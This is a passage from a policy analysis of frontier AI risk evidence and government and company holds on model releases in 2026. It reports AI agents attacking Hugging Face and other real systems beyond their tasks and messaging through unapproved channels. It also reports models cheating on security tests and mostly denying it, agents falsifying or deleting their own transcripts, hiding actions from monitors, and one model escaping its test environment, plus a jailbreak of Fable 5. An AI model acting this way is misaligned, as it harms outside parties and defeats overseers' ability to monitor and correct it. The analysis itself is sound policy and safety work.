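The evidence on biological weapons is weaker. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

AI models already outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory planning. A written test cannot show whether a beginner with a chatbot could do the physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tried to find out with the largest randomised trial of its kind. They gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. (The virus in the trial was a harmless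 one used in gene therapy.)

All participants could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had used AI.

The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through most of the procedures. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

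So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The result also applies only to beginners, who often cannot tell when a model is wrong. A trained biologist might get much more out of the same model. Models have improved since the summer of 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case.

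Still, within its limits, the trial supports the sceptics. So does an older exercise by the research organisation RAND, which Carpenter and colleagues describe. Teams of researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack, and access to a language model made little difference to their plans.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

In the incidents of 2026, models attacked real targets on their own initiative, which is evidence no capability test can provide. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, could exploit software flaws. About 1,200 of them began exchanging messages through a channel OpenAI had not approved. Some 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*.

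The agents were active inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that they ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including login credentials. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets. The breach was serious, but nobody was hurt and the known losses were limited.

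Other developers soon reported similar events. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* describes four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September. In one, a model downloaded user data from a real business and deleted records. In another, a model uploaded a malicious software package that real systems installed. Meta said its models had also hacked real systems during testing.

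AISI also had an incident, in which agents in one of its cyber tests took sustained action against real people that was not part of their task. Hindustan Times reports 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The problem evidently extends beyond any one company's models or test equipment.

AISI has since tested for this tendency by putting models in simulations where they could attack software suppliers outside their assignment. It found that GPT-6 Astra did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. The news site The Next Web reported rates of 29.2% of runs for GPT-6 Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

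Nobody knows how many such incidents there have been. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company had told investigators of more than 80 losses of control while publicly reporting 27. No court has tested the allegations, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience counted 11.3 reported incidents a day across all developers in the 30 days to 7 August, slightly above a peak of 10.5 in March. The increase may partly reflect closer attention, because Hugging Face disclosed its breach during those 30 days and people report more incidents when they are looking for them.

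Counting the harm from drugs was once as hard as counting the harm from AI is now. Carpenter and colleagues note that medicine took more than a century to develop the standard terms, diagnostic tools and reporting systems that make side effects comparable. This work has barely begun for AI incidents.

People also use AI for deliberate attacks. The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget reports that some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after an AI-powered hack. Neither report identifies the model or estimates what the attackers could have done without it, so we cannot yet tell from these attacks how much danger any particular release added.

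### From a stolen dataset to a catastrophe

Some security professionals find the incidents less alarming than the headlines suggest. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed*, written by a manager at the security company Forescout, treats them largely as failures of containment. The testers had left open routes to the outside world, as people who build networks often do, and persistent software found them. Ben Bernstein of Huntress, another security company, blames the researchers who gave OpenAI's agents roughly 200 impossible tasks. The agent was looking for the answers to its test, and a Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026) said it "wasn't trying to break things".

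In some of the Anthropic cases, the testers had told the models they were working in a simulation, but a configuration error left the models connected to the internet. A model that believes its target is fictional has not clearly chosen to harm anyone.

These explanations are good evidence against malice, but weaker evidence that the models are safe. A company that loses its records is harmed just as much if the model was only trying to pass an exam. Ordinary customers will also give agents impossible tasks and connect them to badly configured networks. And OpenAI found that during training it had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in unintended ways, so better containment alone may not remove this behavior.

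The sceptics have a stronger case about catastrophic risk. The agents pursued a narrow goal, somewhat cautiously, and stealing test answers is very different from killing people. For a model to kill people, it would need access to something much more dangerous than a dataset. Its training or a human attacker would have to lead it to use that access, and the people responsible would have to fail to stop it in time. The incidents make some of these steps more plausible, but nobody has observed the whole sequence.

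Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the July attack for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the three called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. This was a personal judgement by someone who had seen more of the evidence than most, and others were much calmer about the same evidence.

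Estimates of the overall danger vary just as widely. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. The estimates that Gan cites run from 5% to 75%. These numbers cover different outcomes and periods. Nobody can check them against a record of past catastrophes, and people who were already worried about AI are more likely to choose a career in AI safety.

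Two narrower forecasts could be checked, and both were badly wrong, in opposite directions. Before the biology trial, a panel of subject experts and skilled forecasters expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to complete the central tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. AISI expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved through 2026, but a model solved it on the first attempt. These errors suggest that expert opinion is a poor measure of a danger, though it is still a good reason to investigate.

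Even so, the evidence of danger is much stronger for frontier AI than it was for genetically modified food. Researchers looked for harm from that food for about two decades, in laboratories and in national health statistics, and established none. Within a few months in 2026, testers showed that AI models could take over simulated company networks, and other models broke into real companies.

Neither technology has a catastrophe on record, but this is weaker reassurance for AI. After 115 harmless crops, up to 2.6% of crops could still be dangerous. The same statistical rule would allow a little over a quarter of models to be dangerous after ten harmless ones. Most of the AI record also comes from models weaker than those now awaiting release. Carpenter and colleagues call judging future risks only by past ones the "Lucretius problem".

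Crop scientists compare a modified plant with the ordinary plant it would replace. A sceptic could argue for a similar comparison with AI. Human hackers already break into companies, so the authority should ask how much a model adds to that risk. It could add a great deal, since a model can do a task that draws on expert skills for $168. The increase will depend on whether defenders, who can use the same models, find and fix the flaws first.

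The evidence is also strongest for cyberattacks, where the rule for blocking may be hard to meet. A loss of a few billion dollars is easy to imagine, but a popular model might bring its users benefits on that scale too, in which case a wrongful release would cost little more than a wrongful block. A wrongful release that led to mass deaths would be far worse than a wrongful block, but the evidence for that risk is mostly inference. The case for blocking a model for fear of extinction therefore needs much more support than what happened to Hugging Face.

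### How well the tests discriminate

Zero Energy perfectly separated GPT-6 Astra from GPT-5.6 Sol by capability, but an approval gate has to separate harmful models from harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy every time, yet it was one of the two models involved in the attack on Hugging Face. An authority that had used Zero Energy as its only test would have approved that model.

Nobody knows how well the AI tests of 2026 distinguish catastrophic models from harmless ones, because no model has turned out to be catastrophic and testers therefore have no such model's scores to compare. The tests' discriminating power, d′, might be closer to 1, where the authority in the worked example should block almost everything, or to 3, where it should pass more than half of the harmless models.

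Testers can at least check whether a score predicts smaller effects in the real world. In the biology trial, the scores were a poor predictor, since models that beat experts on tests did not measurably help beginners with the main outcome. No comparable study has validated the cyber tests. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's list of the further obstacles to a real attack: the attacker has to deal with the model's safeguards, get into the target's network, and avoid or outpace its security team.

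Tests also stop being informative as models improve. AISI warned in April that tests on undefended networks would soon be too easy to distinguish the best models. GPT-6 Astra later scored 100% on Irregular's simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had a related problem in June 2026. Its estimates of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete varied widely, and it did not consider them robust.

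Some models interfere with the measurement. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI gave five leading models computer security tasks and caught all five cheating. Most did not admit it when questioned. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, which could lead to a wrongful block. It can also hide what the model did. METR found that the agents in the July incident had worked out how to falsify or delete their own transcripts, which evaluators rely on.

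A model that can recognise a test is a still more serious problem. If a harmful model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, it will score the same as a harmless one, and d′ will fall towards zero. Running more trials, as in Kaur's calculation, does not help in that case.

One remedy is to monitor the model's reasoning as well as its behaviour. Many frontier models write out their plans in text before they act, and developers commonly have another AI model read this text and flag concerns. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. An authority's tests could therefore get worse just as the models become more dangerous.

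An alarm also helps only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents. The staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. A more sensitive monitor would not have helped much if the staff receiving its warnings still set the threshold for stopping too high.

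### Danger before release

Requiring approval before release would not have prevented most of these incidents, because they happened before anyone asked to release the model. The main attacker in July was an internal research model. Anthropic's and Meta's models broke into real systems during tests. According to California's complaint, another internal OpenAI model escaped its test environment during a training run on 20 September and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the run allegedly continued for two more hours.

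An approval gate could add to this danger because it requires more testing, and many of these models escaped during testing. In September the leaders of Finland and Norway called for mandatory tests before release and a legal ban on selling models that fail them. Such a law would protect customers from models that fail, but not outsiders during testing.

AISI's experience suggests that testers can reduce this risk with a moderate delay. After its own incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they run and reassessed how it designs them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that AISI could resume most of the paused work, less than two months after it disclosed the incident in August.

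Requiring approval before release still helps against misuse, because most criminals cannot use a model until its developer releases it. But a model inside the company poses a danger for as long as it runs, so a long wait for approval exposes outsiders for longer unless the company shuts the model down or contains it securely. Reducing that danger requires rules for the laboratory, such as inspections of test environments or the permit before training that *Certified Safe* proposes. The permit would have covered OpenAI's internal research model only if its planned computation had exceeded the threshold.

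## AI models held back in 2026, and what the holds cost

In 2026, the United States did not require frontier AI models to be approved before release, but several were still delayed. The government held back two releases in June, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic later held back models of their own. The holds of known length lasted from about ten days to six weeks, far shorter than the 23 years that maize 1507 has been held up in Europe. These cases are some of the first evidence of what is lost when a frontier model is delayed, but they offer much less evidence of what the delay prevents.

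### An executive order without a licence

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine the most capable AI models before release if the developer agrees. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the US National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of a covered model can give officials access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can choose those partners with the government. The order states that it authorises no mandatory licence or permit, so it did not create an approval gate.

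The length of the wait was disputed. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reported that Trump had postponed an earlier signing ceremony because he feared a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead.

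A month is a long time in this industry. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) counts eight upgrades to Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models between February and September 2026, about one a month. But officials can test a model while the developer finishes its own checks, so the 30 days need not delay the release by a full month.

The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the benchmark and the voluntary framework. Both of the government's holds came before that date, so they show how officials acted before the process was in place and are little evidence of how well it works.

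### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, used smaller AI systems called classifiers to divert requests about computer security, biology and chemistry to a weaker model (*The Law of Stop*, 2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

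On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop giving either model to foreign nationals without a licence. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The government had still not published the letter in September, but reporters saw copies. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He named this danger but gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times (2026).

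Anthropic received the evidence only verbally. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models. Weaker ones, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit.

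If that is right, the finding was a poor reason to block Fable 5, because an attacker who lost access to it could have done the same work with a model still on sale. Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, but more than 80 security executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, took its side in an open letter.

The government's best defence is that more jailbreaks usually follow the first. Anthropic itself thinks someone will probably find universal jailbreaks, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities at once, and Fable 5's classifiers guarded the full hacking ability of Mythos 5. But the same worry applies to every powerful model that relies on such safeguards. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases.

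Officials may also have feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, according to a single-source report mentioned by Tech Policy Press. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models would not address that fear, which concerns who had the model rather than what one jailbreak revealed. The motive may also have been political. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. The government published no reasons, so outsiders could not tell whether it was acting on a security judgement or a grudge against the company.

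The hold ended in two steps. On 26 June the Commerce Department let about 100 American organisations (Capacity, *Fable5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance*, 2026) use Mythos 5 again. In a letter that day, quoted in Fortune (2026), Lutnick credited "significant progress" to Anthropic's work with the government. On 30 June he withdrew all the controls, citing an evaluation of the risk that the models "now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 came back on 1 July.

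In between, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that stops the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If the researchers thought the old safeguards were that strong, the public probably gained little from 19 days without the model. They may have reached this view only by testing during the suspension, but a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it before its launch.

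### Thirteen days for GPT-5.6

The second, gentler hold came in late June, when two White House offices asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of partners acceptable to the government. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) called this the first time the government had made such a request before a launch. An unnamed source told Axios that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate.

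OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in the company's own tests, the strongest version found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete working attack by itself, and that it fell short of the company's "Critical" level.

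Quartz (2026) reported that the hold ended on 9 July, when the administration approved a broad release. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after talks with officials, and he called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). This suggests the review included some technical work. Outsiders would need to know what the changes were to judge whether the review made the model safer.

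The review covered what customers might do with GPT-5.6, so it did not protect against the attack on Hugging Face days later. The same model took part in that attack during OpenAI's own testing.

### A pass mark that nobody published

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that these two episodes amounted to licensing in disguise. It complains that "no one knows what made them too dangerous to release", or what would make them safe enough. Cato dislikes the FDA's approval process, but thinks this was in some ways worse, because the FDA at least has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks. A company that wanted to contest Lutnick's letter could only talk privately with the people who had sent it.

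The letter's legal basis was also uncertain. The letter relied on a 2018 export control act, and an expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power. Other specialists pointed out that the export rules do not control remote use, which is how customers use a model. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, concluded that without a proper statute the government can act only through "ad hoc legal contortions".

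There is a case for keeping some of the criteria secret. A benchmark that lists the most dangerous hacking tasks might help an attacker, and a developer that knew the exact tasks could train its model to fail them. This argument applies to the test questions, but it is much weaker for the rules on what kind of danger justifies a block, how strong the evidence has to be, who decides, and how a company can appeal. Officials could publish those rules without helping attackers.

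Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. Several bills would set such criteria.

The government deserves credit for changing its decision within three weeks as the safeguards changed, whereas further safety data on modified maize hardly affected European votes. So the suspension was probably not a baseless block in the strict sense, even if the evidence that started it was thin.

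### Holds that companies chose

Companies also held models back without being ordered to. After the escape of 20 September, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models while it strengthened its defences. Training resumed on 1 October, so the pause lasted at most eleven days. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI cut off internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. It resumed training after fixing the flaws they found.

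On 28 September OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Newsday's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reported that the company's own researchers had raised the concerns. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. By December AISI was reporting test results for a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. When a successor follows within about three months, customers lose only the improvement the shelved version would have given them in the meantime. They would lose much more if every successor had the same fault.

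Two days after OpenAI's decision, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the early training of its next model by six weeks, from November to January. He described this as a proactive step, not a response to a particular risk, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic would use the time to move technical staff to safety and security work and to build computing systems that protect its models from theft. It would also wait 14 days before using any newly trained model to help develop the next one. Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety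 and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

This hold is the closest of them to the policy implied by Gan's model. It comes before the stronger AI model exists, so no new danger builds up inside the company during the wait, and Anthropic has said what work it will do in that time. Its weakness is that Anthropic alone decides whether it is satisfied, less than two weeks after it began answering to shareholders. Amodei still opposes a general halt, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

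Holding back a finished model leaves it running inside the company. In November, Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models that many employees thought were too powerful to release safely. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* relays an Anthropic spokesperson's comment that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Meanwhile, the companies can still benefit from models that nobody else has. For example, an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems.

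### What programmers lost

The best measurement of the harm from a hold comes from the Fable 5 suspension, because the government cut off the same people from one model on a known date and let them return to it 19 days later. Hua followed 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days. She measured their pull requests, which are proposed software changes that someone must accept, or "merge", before they take effect. She compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never used Fable 5, to remove the effect of any change that affected everyone on the same day.

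Losing Fable 5 made almost no difference to the programmers, most of whom switched to Opus 4.8. The share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3). The programmers opened 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after access returned.

This outcome could hardly have shown a large benefit, because the group already merged 92.7% of its pull requests within a week before Fable 5 came out. In a sample that Hua checked, pull request authors had accepted 95% of the changes themselves, so a merge shows that a programmer was content with the work but not how long it took. The share merged within one hour had more room to improve. It did not change, but the margin of error was almost six percentage points either way.

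The programmers also had only three days to get used to Fable 5. In those first days, 82% of their pull requests named it, compared with 27% after its return. Anthropic had meanwhile limited how much subscribers could use it, so the drop does not prove that the programmers had stopped valuing it.

Hua suspects that the older model can handle most of what programmers hand over to an AI agent. If so, a short hold prevents little useful work when a close substitute stays on sale. But attackers can use the substitute too, and if it serves them equally well, the hold also prevents little harm, so the small loss of work is no argument for it. The case for a hold is stronger when the older model is good enough for honest users but much less useful to criminals than the new one. That may be true of the strongest hacking models. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, took over a simulated network after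 every earlier model had failed to, although those models already wrote a great deal of ordinary software.

### Lost customers, lost revenue and lost security work

Some customers left, though it is unclear how many left because of the suspension. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. It found that Anthropic's share of the traffic fell from 20.7% in the week of the release to 17.6% in the last week of June. Anthropic's volume fell by about 5% while the whole market grew.

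That comparison starts from an unusually good week, since Anthropic's share had been 19.1% the week before. The Chinese company Z.ai also released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, at a tenth of Fable 5's price, and the new model had 6.7% of the traffic by the end of the month. Many developers would have tried it even without the hold. Forrester, a research firm cited in the same post, judged that Anthropic's direct loss was limited, because customers had not had time to build much on a model that was available for three days.

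A longer-lasting harm may be lost trust in American suppliers. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) points out that the directive showed customers that an administrative order can remove a commercial model at any time, without notice and usually without contractual remedy. CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, claims that European and Asian customers now look to less erratic suppliers, but gives no figures.

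No one has published an estimate of the revenue lost to either government hold. Amodei called Anthropic's own postponements "costly delays" but gave no amount. The company still raised a record $81 billion when it went public on 19 November, so the suspension evidently did not deter investors. Share prices reflect too many other things to show what the suspension cost.

Nobody has estimated how much security work went undone either, and that may be the most serious loss. Mythos 5 was meant to help defenders find flaws before attackers did, and all of them lost access to it for two weeks, some for longer. OpenAI similarly complained that the process for GPT-5.6 kept the best tools from cyber defenders, among others. Researchers could estimate the loss by counting the flaws that the same organisations found and repaired in the weeks before, during and after the suspension. Without such a count,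 we can't rule out that the hold left more systems exposed than it protected.

### What the time bought

The clearest gain came from OpenAI's September pause. OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool built into widely used web software, while testing the company's defences. An attacker could have used the flaw to run code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the error in February without knowing it was dangerous, but had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI's warning, and everyone who installs it is safer, including people who have never used AI.

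OpenAI could perhaps have run the same exercise without stopping its training, but a pause frees staff and computing power and removes the temptation to put off repairs. In October METR and another research organisation, Redwood, reported further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. They had found these in a pilot review earlier in the year, so the pause did not lead to their discovery. OpenAI says it has patched all the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

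The Fable 5 suspension led to the new classifier, a draft industry scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is, and a promise of earlier government access to Anthropic's future models. The classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so the suspension has continued to cause users minor disruption since it ended on 1 July.

### Total holds and partial restrictions

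Lutnick's order allowed Americans to keep using both models, but Anthropic could not tell Americans from foreigners, so everyone lost access. A regulator that wants a narrow restriction has to first check that the company can apply it.

| Form of hold | Example | Who still has access | What it fails to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Fable 5 in June | The developer | Attacks with other models, accidents inside the company |
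| Most customers | GPT-5.6 until 9 July | A small group of approved partners | Leaks and theft from approved partners |
| Dangerous uses | Fable 5's classifiers, the limits on GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities | Everyone, for most tasks | Requests that slip past the safeguards |
| Training | OpenAI in September | Users of existing models | Attacks with existing models, progress by rivals |

Restricting only a model's dangerous uses deprives customers of the least if the model turns out to be harmless. OpenAI did this in September when it released GPT-6 Astra but limited access to its full cyber abilities. Most customers have no use for those abilities, so they lost little.

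A restriction on uses works only as well as the filter that enforces it. Anthropic sets its classifiers to stop some requests that are probably harmless, because this catches more of the harmful ones. This is the same tradeoff between wrongful blocks and wrongful releases as at an approval gate, but it applies to every request. An attacker can also try again, and even a filter that stops 99% of attempts will probably let through at least one of 100 independent attempts. Anthropic replies that the little that still gets past its new classifier is not detailed enough to help an attacker, and that it also monitors for misuse.

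Restricting who may use a model depends less on filters. It can also give defenders a strong hacking model some weeks before the public gets it, so they can fix flaws that others would later exploit. The June executive order allows this by letting officials and developers choose early partners together. The suspension ten days later had the opposite effect, because it took Mythos 5 away from the defenders while attackers could still use every other model on the market.

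When officials approve access customer by customer, they also decide which companies get the best tools first, which is a drawback. Altman said he did not like the government "picking winners and losers".

Neither kind of restriction reduces danger inside the company. If a model may break out during training, only stopping the run or containing the model better will help. A total hold is therefore easiest to justify when the model is hard to control, as OpenAI's researchers feared GPT-6.1 Astra would be. If the worry is that criminals might misuse a model, a partial restriction will usually keep most of the protection and preserve much more of the benefit than a total hold.

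### What nobody can observe

None of these cases shows how much harm a hold prevented, because nobody can observe what the model would have done had it been available. If nothing bad happened in June, the suspension may have worked, or there may have been nothing to prevent. Hua could estimate the cost by comparing Fable 5's users with other programmers, but there is no similar comparison for estimating the harm from an attack that didn't happen.

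Critics of the FDA say that officials are too cautious because the victims of delay are invisible. But when Fable 5 was suspended, its users knew exactly what they had lost and complained the same evening, while anyone the suspension protected will never know it. This may make governments less inclined to recall an AI model than to delay one the public has not yet tried.

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 eventually reached the public, and neither has caused a catastrophe. That is weak evidence that the holds were wrongful blocks, because both companies changed their safeguards before release and two models are a very small sample. By the statistical rule used for the 115 crops, two harmless models are compatible with up to 78% of such models being dangerous.

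Companies withheld the models that worried them most, so those models are not a representative sample. The losses from these holds are also a poor guide to the losses from a longer one. Programmers who lost a three-day-old model for 19 days could return to one they already knew. A year's delay would last about twenty times as long, but the loss could be far more than twenty times as large because programmers would miss several generations of improvement.

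## Which parts of gridlock remain wasteful when the danger is real

A year without new models would be a large loss, so it matters whether an authority that imposes such a delay is responding to danger or to something else. A test for a baseless block is whether the authority would still have blocked the product if the evidence on risk had been the opposite.

Evidence here means anything that bears on the probability of serious harm (p) or the loss from a wrongful release (L). A strict gate that gives no weight to a weak test can therefore still have a basis in other evidence.

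To judge whether an authority responds to evidence, outsiders can compare how often it blocks harmful and harmless products, since nobody can rerun a decision with the opposite evidence. In the AI-like example with a d′ of 3, the gate stops 99.8% of harmful models and 43% of harmless ones. If its decisions didn't depend on the evidence, the two shares would be equal. Outsiders can also ask officials, before the results arrive, which result would lead them to release the product. Officials who can't name one are probably not deciding on risk.

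### Why arbitrary blocks can help and still be bad policy

Suppose an authority blocks a share r of all models without regard to their danger, perhaps because some votes deadlock and others don't. A blocked model causes a loss of B if it was harmless, and a released model causes a loss of L if it was harmful. The average loss per model is

expected cost = r(1 − p)B + (1 − r)pL

which is the same as

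expected cost = pL + r × [(1 − p)B − pL]

The cost is linear in r. If the bracket is positive, each extra block raises the cost and the authority should block nothing; if it is negative, the authority should block everything. The bracket changes sign at p = B/(B + L), the threshold for deciding without a test. Blocking some models at random is therefore never better than the better of blocking all or blocking none.

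| Share blocked at random | Cost in the GMO-like case (p = 0.001, L = 10, B = 1) | Cost in the AI-like case (p = 0.05, L = 1,000, B = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 | 50 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 20.6 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.95 |

In the GMO-like case, arbitrary blocks are almost entirely wasteful, as critics of European regulation say. In the AI-like case, blocking 60% of models at random lowers the expected loss from 50 to 20.6, so abolishing those blocks without replacing them would more than double it. When the danger is real, therefore, showing that gridlock is arbitrary is not enough to justify removing it.

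It is still a poor way to reduce harm. Blocking everything results in less than a twentieth of the loss, and the gate with a d′ of 3 results in a loss of only 0.53 while letting through most harmless models.

Real gridlock may be even worse than blocking models at random, because companies with good lawyers and political friends may get through more easily and may also have the most powerful models. If a procedure blocked 60% of harmless models but only 30% of harmful ones, the loss would be 35.6, about 70% of the loss with no gate.

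### Votes, repeated tests and missing criteria

European governments seem to ignore the scientific assessment when they vote on modified crops. If so, the scientific work does little more than lead to a vote.

An American proposal could reproduce this. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) describes Representative Pramila Jayapal's planned National AI Charter Act, which would require AI companies to hold a federal charter and renew it every ten years. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need congressional approval. High-risk systems would also undergo tests in isolated government facilities before release, but members of Congress could vote against a company over its politics or its data centres, whatever the test results.

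The best defence of such votes is democratic consent. People who never use AI could die in a catastrophe, so they deserve a say in how much risk companies may take. But legislators can give them that say without voting on each company or product. They could vote on how many harmless models they would hold back to stop one harmful one, and leave assessors to apply that ratio to each model.

Authorities also waste time when they repeatedly examine a company's testing methods without learning anything new about the hazard, as when EFSA asked for a second rat study of maize 1507. An extra test is worth waiting for only if some possible result would change the decision. AI regulators have a better reason to change their methods than food regulators, because AI tests become too easy within months and some models may recognise them. But they should still be able to explain what the old test might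 have missed.

A company cannot work towards approval if it doesn't know what standard its model must meet. This was the main complaint about the holds of June 2026. If nobody yet knows the right pass mark for a frontier model, that is a reason for officials to publish a provisional one with a date for revising it, since leaving it unwritten would not make it more accurate.

### The wrong scope and idle waiting

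The European directive selects crops for review based on how they were bred. The nearest equivalent in AI is a threshold based on the computation used in training. Computation is a better guide to danger than breeding method, because models trained with more of it are usually more capable. It is also easy to predict, so a company knows before training whether the rules will apply. But as training methods improve, less computation can produce an equally dangerous model, and a fixed threshold will miss it. An authority can correct this by also testing what models can do.

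Idle waiting is harder to defend. A month in an official's queue gives the world another month to prepare, and software companies may use it to repair flaws that a new model could exploit. If that is the purpose of the delay, the authority should give those companies early access to the model and end the delay once they have made the repairs. Otherwise nobody knows whether the delay achieved anything.

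### What deadlines did to drug reviews

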